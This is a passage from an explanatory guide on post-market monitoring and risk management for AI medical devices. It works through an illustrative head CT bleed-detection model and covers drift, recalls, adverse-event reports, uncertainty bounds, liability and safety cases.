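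The panel can get a more precise estimate by concentrating on scans that scored just below the operating threshold. Half of the model's misses are among the 1,940 scans with the highest scores below it. Rereading all of those and a tenth of the rest would cost about €35,000 and narrow the interval to between 89% and 96%. Both estimates assume that scans are chosen at random within each group and that the panel finds every bleed. If hospitals instead sent the scans that worried them, the weights would be wrong.

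Late diagnoses cause a similar error. Radiologists confirm most flagged bleeds the same day, but a bleed that both the model and the radiologist missed may be found only when the patient returns weeks later. Recent months therefore look better than they were. The manufacturer could wait 90 days before counting any scan, which adds three months to every delay in the earlier table. It could instead count only diagnoses made within 30 days, both now and in the original data. This is quicker, but valid only if missed bleeds take as long to diagnose as they did before. If the hospital began recalling patients sooner, more misses would appear within 30 days and the model would seem to have got worse.

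### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Software that predicts a future illness has another problem, because a correct alert can look wrong if it leads to treatment that prevents the illness. Suppose a sepsis model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. If doctors give antibiotics promptly and prevent 40 of those cases, only 20 patients go into shock, and the alerts appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 60%. If doctors responded faster and prevented more cases, the model would look even worse. The head CT software doesn't have this problem, since treating a bleed doesn't remove it from the scan.

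One response is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the alert hasn't changed. But doctors mostly treat patients with high scores, so most untreated patients are low-risk. Overall accuracy in the untreated group can also change just because doctors have begun to treat more people.

Feng and colleagues show that monitoring untreated patients can still work if the monitor compares patients with similar scores. For example, it might follow how many untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% become ill. The result is valid under either of two assumptions:

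- Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Doctors may use other information, provided the monitor takes account of it too.
- Doctors may use information that nobody recorded, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain score would become ill untreated, but only 20% of those whom doctors leave untreated do, because doctors pick out the sickest. If the 10-point gap never changes, a rise from 20% to 28% in the untreated group means that the true risk has risen from 30% to 38%.

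Neither assumption is easy to check. The second would fail if doctors came to trust the software and stopped using their own judgement to pick out the sickest patients. Feng and colleagues discuss evidence that clinicians' trust in TREWS, a sepsis alert, depended on their earlier experience with it, so the gap could well change. If doctors eventually treated nearly everyone with a high score, there would be too few untreated patients for anyone to detect a decline.

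A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding alerts from a random group of patients, but this would be hard to justify once there was good evidence that the alerts save lives. Withholding alerts might be acceptable if they are low-risk and their benefit is still in doubt.

The same researchers applied their method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records from a group of hospitals. The locked version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic because its predicted risks no longer matched how often patients became ill. A version that the researchers continually retrained stayed well calibrated. This is good evidence that real changes in care can make a locked model less reliable, although a wrong nausea prediction does little harm compared with a missed bleed.

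### What recalls reveal

In the United States, a company that recalls a device may remove it from use or only correct a fault. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls of AI devices through November 2024, including 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 for delays or loss of function. Of the 182, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. By the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

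The risk of recall fell with time. About 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. This could mean that most faults appear early, which would favour intensive monitoring in the first year. It could also mean that companies check new products more closely, or that slow drift rarely leads to a recall. The study left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so it probably missed some corrections.

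Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason. Listed companies may also have more customers who could notice a fault.

Ren and colleagues compared recalls with reports in the FDA's adverse-event database and safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. Of 903 devices, 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. Eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, so a hospital that relied on these sources would have missed about half of the recalled devices.

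Among the 43 recalled devices, the most common problems were with how people used the device, which affected 12. Devices with such problems had a recall rate about 3.3 times higher than devices without them, although the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7. This evidence of a link is suggestive at best, but it supports monitoring how people use the device as well as how the model performs.

### What adverse-event reports capture

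Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices.

Most of the reports concerned a few products, chiefly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but their own breakdown gives 82% for the four most-reported types of product. Either figure is high, but neither shows that these products are worse than others. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, and the makers of these products may simply report more diligently.

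The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't state whether the person reporting was a health professional. Only two reports recorded a death, and neither narrative indicated that the device was responsible.

A more basic problem is that a single wrong answer may not be a malfunction. Poor calibration, for example, shows up only across many patients, so nobody who sees one patient at a time can report it.

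The head CT software has the same problem. It misses 80 bleeds a year even when it works as intended, so a radiologist who finds one of them has little reason to report it, and the patient has come to no harm. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the software would miss 70 more bleeds a year, perhaps without anyone reporting them. Adverse-event reports are better suited to faults that one person can recognise, such as an alarm that never reached the nurse.

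Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update on changes in the training data, the conditions of use and the device's performance. These updates would be better for detecting drift than reports of single events. Quarterly figures for the head CT software would include about 250 bleeds if someone checked every diagnosis, enough to detect a fall to 85%, but only about 25 if someone checked a tenth of the diagnoses.

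### The FDA's request for comment and the ECRI project

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The FDA noted that most devices are tested on stored data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. Its questions covered measures, data sources, the balance between automated monitoring and expert review, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' behaviour affects performance. It was particularly interested in methods already used on a large scale. The request, which closed on 1 December 2025, set no requirements and was not draft guidance.

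The American Hospital Association urged the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and to address the shortage of money and infrastructure for monitoring, according to 24x7. Cost is a reasonable concern. A large hospital network might be able to pay €35,000 a year for second readings of one device's scans, but it may use dozens of devices. A small hospital would also see far fewer bleeds to learn from.

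The FDA has since begun to pay for shared monitoring of how AI devices perform in actual use, under a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and evaluation reports, and that recruitment will run until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, results are unlikely before 2028.

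ECRI had already extended its network for reporting medical device problems to include AI errors and, according to Health Data Management, has begun to receive reports of them. Like MAUDE, that network depends on someone noticing an error. The new project could detect declines in performance that no single user would notice, provided the hospitals confirm enough diagnoses, including those of patients the devices didn't flag.

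## Combining the evidence into a decision

In the manufacturer's tests of the head CT software, the model had a sensitivity of 92% (lower bound 90%). Radiologists caught 85% of its misses (lower bound 79%) and wrongly overrode 1% of its correct flags. Each bound is the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval. All figures for this device are again illustrative.

The best estimate is that, of 1,000 bleeds a year, the model misses 80. The radiologists miss 12 of those and dismiss about 9 that the model flagged, for a total of 21 missed bleeds, which is within the limit of 25. If the model's detection rate and the radiologists' detection rate for bleeds it misses are both at their lower bounds, the model misses 100. The radiologists then miss 21 of those and dismiss about 9 that the model flagged, for a total of 30, which exceeds the limit. The same test results can therefore support a pass or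 a fail, depending on how the company treats uncertainty.

### Stacked bounds and joint simulation

Using both lower bounds at once is cautious because it assumes that both tests overstated the device's performance. If their errors are independent, the chance that both did so by this much is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400.

A joint simulation lets the two values vary separately:

1. Draw a sensitivity at random from a bell curve centred on 92%, with 5% of its area below 90%.
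2. Draw a catch rate from a bell curve centred on 85%, with 5% of its area below 79%.
3. Calculate the number of missed bleeds.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and sort the totals.

About 95% of the totals are 27 or lower, and 13% are above 25. Only 1% are above 30, so combining two 95% bounds amounts to requiring about 99% confidence in the total. The gap between the combined bounds and the simulation widens with each additional uncertain quantity. Both calculations so far treat the 1% override rate as exact, but if it came from 1,280 independent readings, its upper bound would be about 1.5%. Combining all three bounds would then give 34 missed bleeds, while the simulation would give between 28 and 29.

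The simulation can also be too optimistic because it assumes that the errors are unrelated. If the hospital's bleeds are fainter than those in the tests, the model will miss more of them and the radiologists will catch fewer of its misses. If sensitivity and catch rate were perfectly correlated, the simulation would give 30, the same as stacking. A company that assumes independence should explain why.

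The risk management plan has to contain both the limits and the method for evaluating the overall residual risk, so it should specify the confidence level and whether to use stacking or simulation. Otherwise, a team could wait for the results and pick whichever calculation gave the answer it wanted. Suppose this company's plan specified a joint simulation at 95% confidence. The result is 27, so the device fails its criterion, even though it probably meets the limit. At 80% confidence, the simulated figure is 24 and the device would pass.

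### What the manufacturer can do next

**More testing** would help if the device is as good as it seems. Suppose the company tested the model on 1,250 bleeds and had 24 radiologists each read 100 of its misses. If the estimates stayed at 92% and 85%, the simulated upper bound would fall to just under 25. Collecting that many bleeds would take the network 15 months. If those estimates are exactly right, the larger study would still have only about a 50% chance of passing. The company also can't keep adding scans until the device passes, unless its statistical method allows for repeated analyses as data accumulate.

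**A narrower intended use** can improve the manufacturer's figures while leaving patients worse off. Suppose radiologists catch 92% of the model's misses by day and 78% at night, with half the bleeds in each period. With the software, they miss about 8 bleeds by day and 13 at night. Half the annual limit is 12.5, so the device passes by day and narrowly fails at night. Without the software, the night radiologists miss 30 bleeds, so restricting it to daytime would raise the network's total from 21 to 38.

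A redesign could mean a new model, which would need new tests of both the model and the radiologists. A smaller change, costing about €19,000 a year, would be to require a colleague's opinion before a radiologist dismisses a flag. If the colleague caught half of the 9 wrongly dismissed bleeds, the total would fall to about 17. The verdict would then depend on how the upper bound is calculated, because simulation would give 23, which passes, and stacking would give 25.5, which doesn't.

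**Release with conditions** means starting in one network, with a rule for stopping. For example, a panel could promptly reread every scan that the radiologists reported as free of blood, and the company could withdraw the software if the panel found 16 or more missed bleeds in six months. If the true rate is 21 a year, the chance of stopping needlessly is 7%. The chance of stopping rises to 84% if the software is no better than unaided care, at 40 missed bleeds a year. Six months of rereading would cost about €95,000, but the hospital could call back the patients whose bleeds the panel found. This trial couldn't distinguish 21 missed bleeds a year from 25, so it protects against a serious mistake in the estimate but not a small one.

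**No release** leaves patients with current care, in which radiologists miss 40 bleeds. Withholding the device is the right choice if the device does more harm than it prevents, which depends on harms other than missed bleeds.

### When one control weakens another

Lowering the operating threshold also appears to let the device pass. It raises the model's sensitivity to 96% and halves its misses to 40, but adds 1,900 false alarms. If nothing else changes, the radiologists miss 6 of those 40 bleeds and dismiss about 10 that the model flagged, for a total of about 16 missed bleeds.

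But the manufacturer measured the catch rate at the old threshold. With twice as many false alarms, radiologists have less time for unflagged scans and may trust the flags less.

| Operating threshold | Catch rate | Override rate | Missed bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 85% | 1% | 21.2 |
| Lower | 85% | 1% | 15.6 |
| Lower | 71% | 1% | 21.2 |
| Lower | 60% | 1% | 25.6 |
| Lower | 85% | 2% | 25.2 |
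| Lower | 60% | 2% | 35.2 |

The lower threshold reduces missed bleeds only if the catch rate stays above 71%. At 60%, the total exceeds the limit again, and a rise in the override rate from 1% to 2% would have almost the same effect. A company that tested each control alone and combined the results would predict 16 missed bleeds but might get 26 or 35. To find the actual number, it has to repeat the reader study at the new threshold.

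Manufacturers must check whether a risk control creates new risks. ISO's 2025 draft adds nothing specific to machine learning about this check, although a learned model makes it unusually easy to trade one type of error for another. Here the added risk falls on patients who wait while radiologists read false alarms, so a study that counts only missed bleeds will not detect it.

### Weighing a failed risk against the benefits

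Under ISO 14971, further risk control must be impracticable before a manufacturer can argue that the benefits outweigh a risk that fails its criterion. The head CT manufacturer can still try second opinions on dismissed flags, so it has to do that first.

The EU duty to reduce risks as far as possible supports the same conclusion. According to *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, this duty also applies while manufacturers develop the model.

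If the company tries second opinions and finds that colleagues nearly always agree with the dismissal, it can then compare the missed bleeds with the benefits to health. Even at the simulated upper bound, radiologists miss 27 bleeds with the software and 40 without it. The case for accepting the risk looks strong, but the figure of 40 comes from this network, and a hospital with better radiologists has less to gain. The company must also avoid counting the same benefit twice, as both fewer missed bleeds and "improved detection".

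Savings in staff time shouldn't count as a benefit unless they improve someone's care. The analysis should also give the company's reasons for setting a limit of 25 and for now proposing to exceed it. If the company set the limit because competing products already achieve it, a comparison with unaided radiologists doesn't justify exceeding it.

### Adding up the overall residual risk

The total also includes the 1.5 serious harms a year from delays after false alarms and the 0.9 from system outages. The table is based on the assumption that harm from delays rises in proportion to the number of false alarms. As before, every five missed bleeds count as one serious harm.

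| Option | Missed bleeds | Harm from missed bleeds | Harm from delays | Harm from outages | Total serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 40 | 8.0 | – | – | 8.0 |
| Current threshold | 21 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Current threshold, second opinion on dismissed flags | 17 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Lower threshold, catch rate 85% | 16 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Lower threshold, catch rate 60% | 26 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 9.0 |

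The lower threshold is worse than the current one even if the catch rate doesn't fall, because the extra delays cause more harm than the extra flags prevent. It also breaks the separate limit of 2 serious harms a year from delays.

The total also changes the assessment of the current version. It causes about 7.8 serious harms a year with 27 missed bleeds, barely fewer than care without the software, and 8.4 with 30, which is more. Faster treatment of correctly flagged patients might make the device better overall than care without it, but the company would need evidence of this.

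The manufacturer should therefore not release the current version. It should add the second opinion and test it with the radiologists. The test should also measure how often colleagues accept false alarms as real. If the total is near 17 and the simulated upper bound is below 25, the manufacturer can release the software in one network under the stopping rule. Patients would then probably be better off than they are now, with a margin for some error in the estimates.

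Before any sale, ISO 14971 also requires a review of whether the company has carried out its plan and has a way to collect information after release, and whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. The company must tell users about the significant risks that remain. For this device, it must give hospitals the estimated number of missed bleeds with its range, and separate figures for day and night if they differ.

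### Who answers for the radiologist's reading

The manufacturer has to show that radiologists catch enough of the model's misses, but it doesn't employ the radiologists. The hospital decides how many of them work at night, and each radiologist decides how closely to look at the images.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The association would instead hold manufacturers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that require the use of a product. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

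Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association's issue brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties. The association argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such clauses can make a customer pay for claims against the vendor.

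This complaint is reasonable if the bleed was missed on a night when one radiologist had 60 scans to read, but less convincing if the radiologist had enough time and barely looked. The head CT software is acceptable only because someone checks the scans it doesn't flag, so removing all responsibility for that check would also undermine the case for the device.

Hospitals want manufacturers to do most of the monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that vendors must be responsible for the "ongoing integrity" of their tools, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in opaque models and some rural hospitals lack the staff to try. MedTech Dive reports that the American College of Surgeons took a similar position. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports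 that provider groups have since made the same argument about generative devices.

In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argues that existing rules are enough because they already cover feedback, complaints and faulty products. It has also suggested that locked models may not need monitoring after release. The argument against duplicate rules is fair, but the claim about locked models is weak because these models are still subject to drift, which complaints are unlikely to reveal.

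The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include manufacturers and health systems, lists users' reliance on a device and the availability of "meaningful human oversight" among the factors that affect residual risk. Measuring the catch rate is compatible with this view if "availability" means more than having a doctor's name on the report.

Courts may divide responsibility differently from how a manufacturer does in its risk file. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a licence may settle who pays, but it isn't evidence that doctors catch the tool's errors. A manufacturer that relies on the radiologist in its risk file but disclaims the result in its contract is taking credit for a control while leaving others responsible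 if it fails.

A better arrangement would give each party responsibility for what it controls. The manufacturer would measure the catch rate in a study and state the reading time, radiologists' experience and display used. The hospital would agree to maintain those conditions and report changes, and the radiologist would read every scan. If a hospital won't accept the conditions, the manufacturer shouldn't assume a catch rate of 85% there.

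### Setting out the argument as a safety case

A risk file can contain every test without explaining why the tests justify the decision. A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The safety case for the head CT software with second opinions might begin like this, assuming the new tests succeed.

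| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Radiologists using the software in this network miss no more than 25 bleeds per 20,000 scans |
| Argument | A bleed goes unreported only if the model and the radiologist both miss it, or if the radiologist and a colleague dismiss a correct flag; the sum of the two is below 25 |
| Evidence | The test of the model, the reader study, the test of second opinions and the joint simulation |
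| Doubts | Radiologists may search harder in a study than at work; the reference panel may have missed faint bleeds; next year's scanners may differ |

Writing out the argument can expose a gap. This argument depends on every scan reaching a radiologist in time, so it needs another branch for outages and delays.

Engineers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS for the machine-learning part of such a case. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) combine a process for generating evidence with reusable patterns of argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, which applies the method to a car's emergency braking system, describes six stages and 34 items of evidence. The first stage covers the safety requirements of the whole system and the model's role in it. The later stages cover the model's own requirements,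 data, training, verification and deployment.

Starting with the whole system would have helped the head CT manufacturer. With a catch rate of 85% and an override rate of 1%, the model needs a sensitivity of at least 89.3% to keep missed bleeds to 25. If the catch rate is only 79%, the model needs at least 92.5%. The company's original test required proof only that sensitivity was above 88%, so a model could have passed even if its sensitivity was too low to keep the system within that limit on missed bleeds.

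*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, an experimental system that suggests doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The system learned from hospital records by reinforcement learning, which rewards decisions that lead to good outcomes, in this case survival at 90 days.

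The team used expert opinion and earlier research to define four dangerous decisions. One was giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, and another was giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The team checked for these decisions at 984,269 points in the records. Clinicians had made them 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician would have made them 20,079 times. After the team retrained the system with a penalty for each dangerous decision, it would have made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

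For each danger, Festor and colleagues set out the possible harm, the change to the model, the new evidence and the remaining doubts. They note that no clear threshold defines low blood pressure, and that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure. This layout is a good example for a risk file because a reader can see which evidence each doubt affects.

The evidence of safety is limited. The reported counts come from the system's training data, so they don't show how it would perform on new patients. The records may also omit good reasons for some of the clinicians' decisions. Most of the dangerous recommendations remained after retraining, because a penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. A fixed rule could block them all but might also block the right treatment for a patient with a brain injury. The team describes its approach as necessary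 but not sufficient, and the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept.

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) presents a case for an artificial pancreas, a system that controls insulin doses and uses a learned model to predict blood glucose. Its template includes patient profiles, so a similar case for the head CT software could make a separate claim for patients on blood thinners.

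### The risk of confirmation bias

One objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, because a team that has to argue that its device is safe may look for evidence that supports this conclusion. The head CT team might cite the reader study and leave out a pilot in which night radiologists caught only 70% of the model's misses, which could make a false conclusion persuasive.

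This has happened outside medicine. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people involved in its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that the bias doesn't come from the format. A team that wants to release its product can be just as selective in a table of hazards, where missing steps in the reasoning are harder to see. An explicit argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge, though this helps only if they have the time, the data and a reason to do so.

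Another reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the work. The company can ask someone outside the project to argue that radiologists using the software miss more than 25 bleeds, and give that person the raw results, including those from abandoned versions. Each doubt then needs a test that could confirm it and a named person to run the test. This too can become a ritual if the team lists only doubts it can easily answer.

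Fixing the criterion and the calculation in advance is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. The head CT team may sincerely believe that its device is safe, but a simulated upper bound of 27 still exceeds the limit of 25.

### Common faults in a risk file

RAPS reports that risk management is among the most frequent subjects of observations in FDA inspections under the agency's new quality system rules. NSF warns that a well-formatted file can cite ISO's machine-learning guidance at every clause and still fail serious scrutiny. A reviewer can learn more by following one hazard through the whole file, because ISO 14971 requires a traceable path from each hazard to its controls, their verification and the residual risk.

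| Fault | Sign that a reviewer can look for |
|---|---|
| The company set the limit after seeing the results | The limit has a later date than the test report, or sits just above the measured value |
| The file treats the presence of a control as proof that it works | The evidence for a warning is a screenshot or a software test, with no study of users |
| The company guessed the probabilities | Every control lowers the risk by exactly one category, and no estimate has a source or a unit |
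| The file relies on human oversight without measuring it | "The physician reviews the result" appears beside many hazards, with no catch rate |
| The calculation ignores uncertainty | The file compares a single percentage with the limit and gives no interval |
| The calculation assumes that controls don't affect one another | The company multiplied their separate results and never tested them together |
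| Nobody looked for risks that the controls create | The column for new risks contains "none" in every row |
| The evidence belongs to a different product | The model version or operating threshold in the test report differs from the one on sale |
| Nobody evaluated the overall residual risk | The conclusion is only that each individual risk is acceptable |
| The monitoring plan can't lead to action | It promises "periodic review" but gives no trigger, sample size or responsible person |
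| The company copied its list of hazards | The entries follow the order of ISO's table and mention nothing particular to the device |

Selective reporting is harder to spot because the file doesn't show that results were omitted. A reviewer can ask for the log of every time someone ran a model on the test scans, and for the results of any runs missing from the file.
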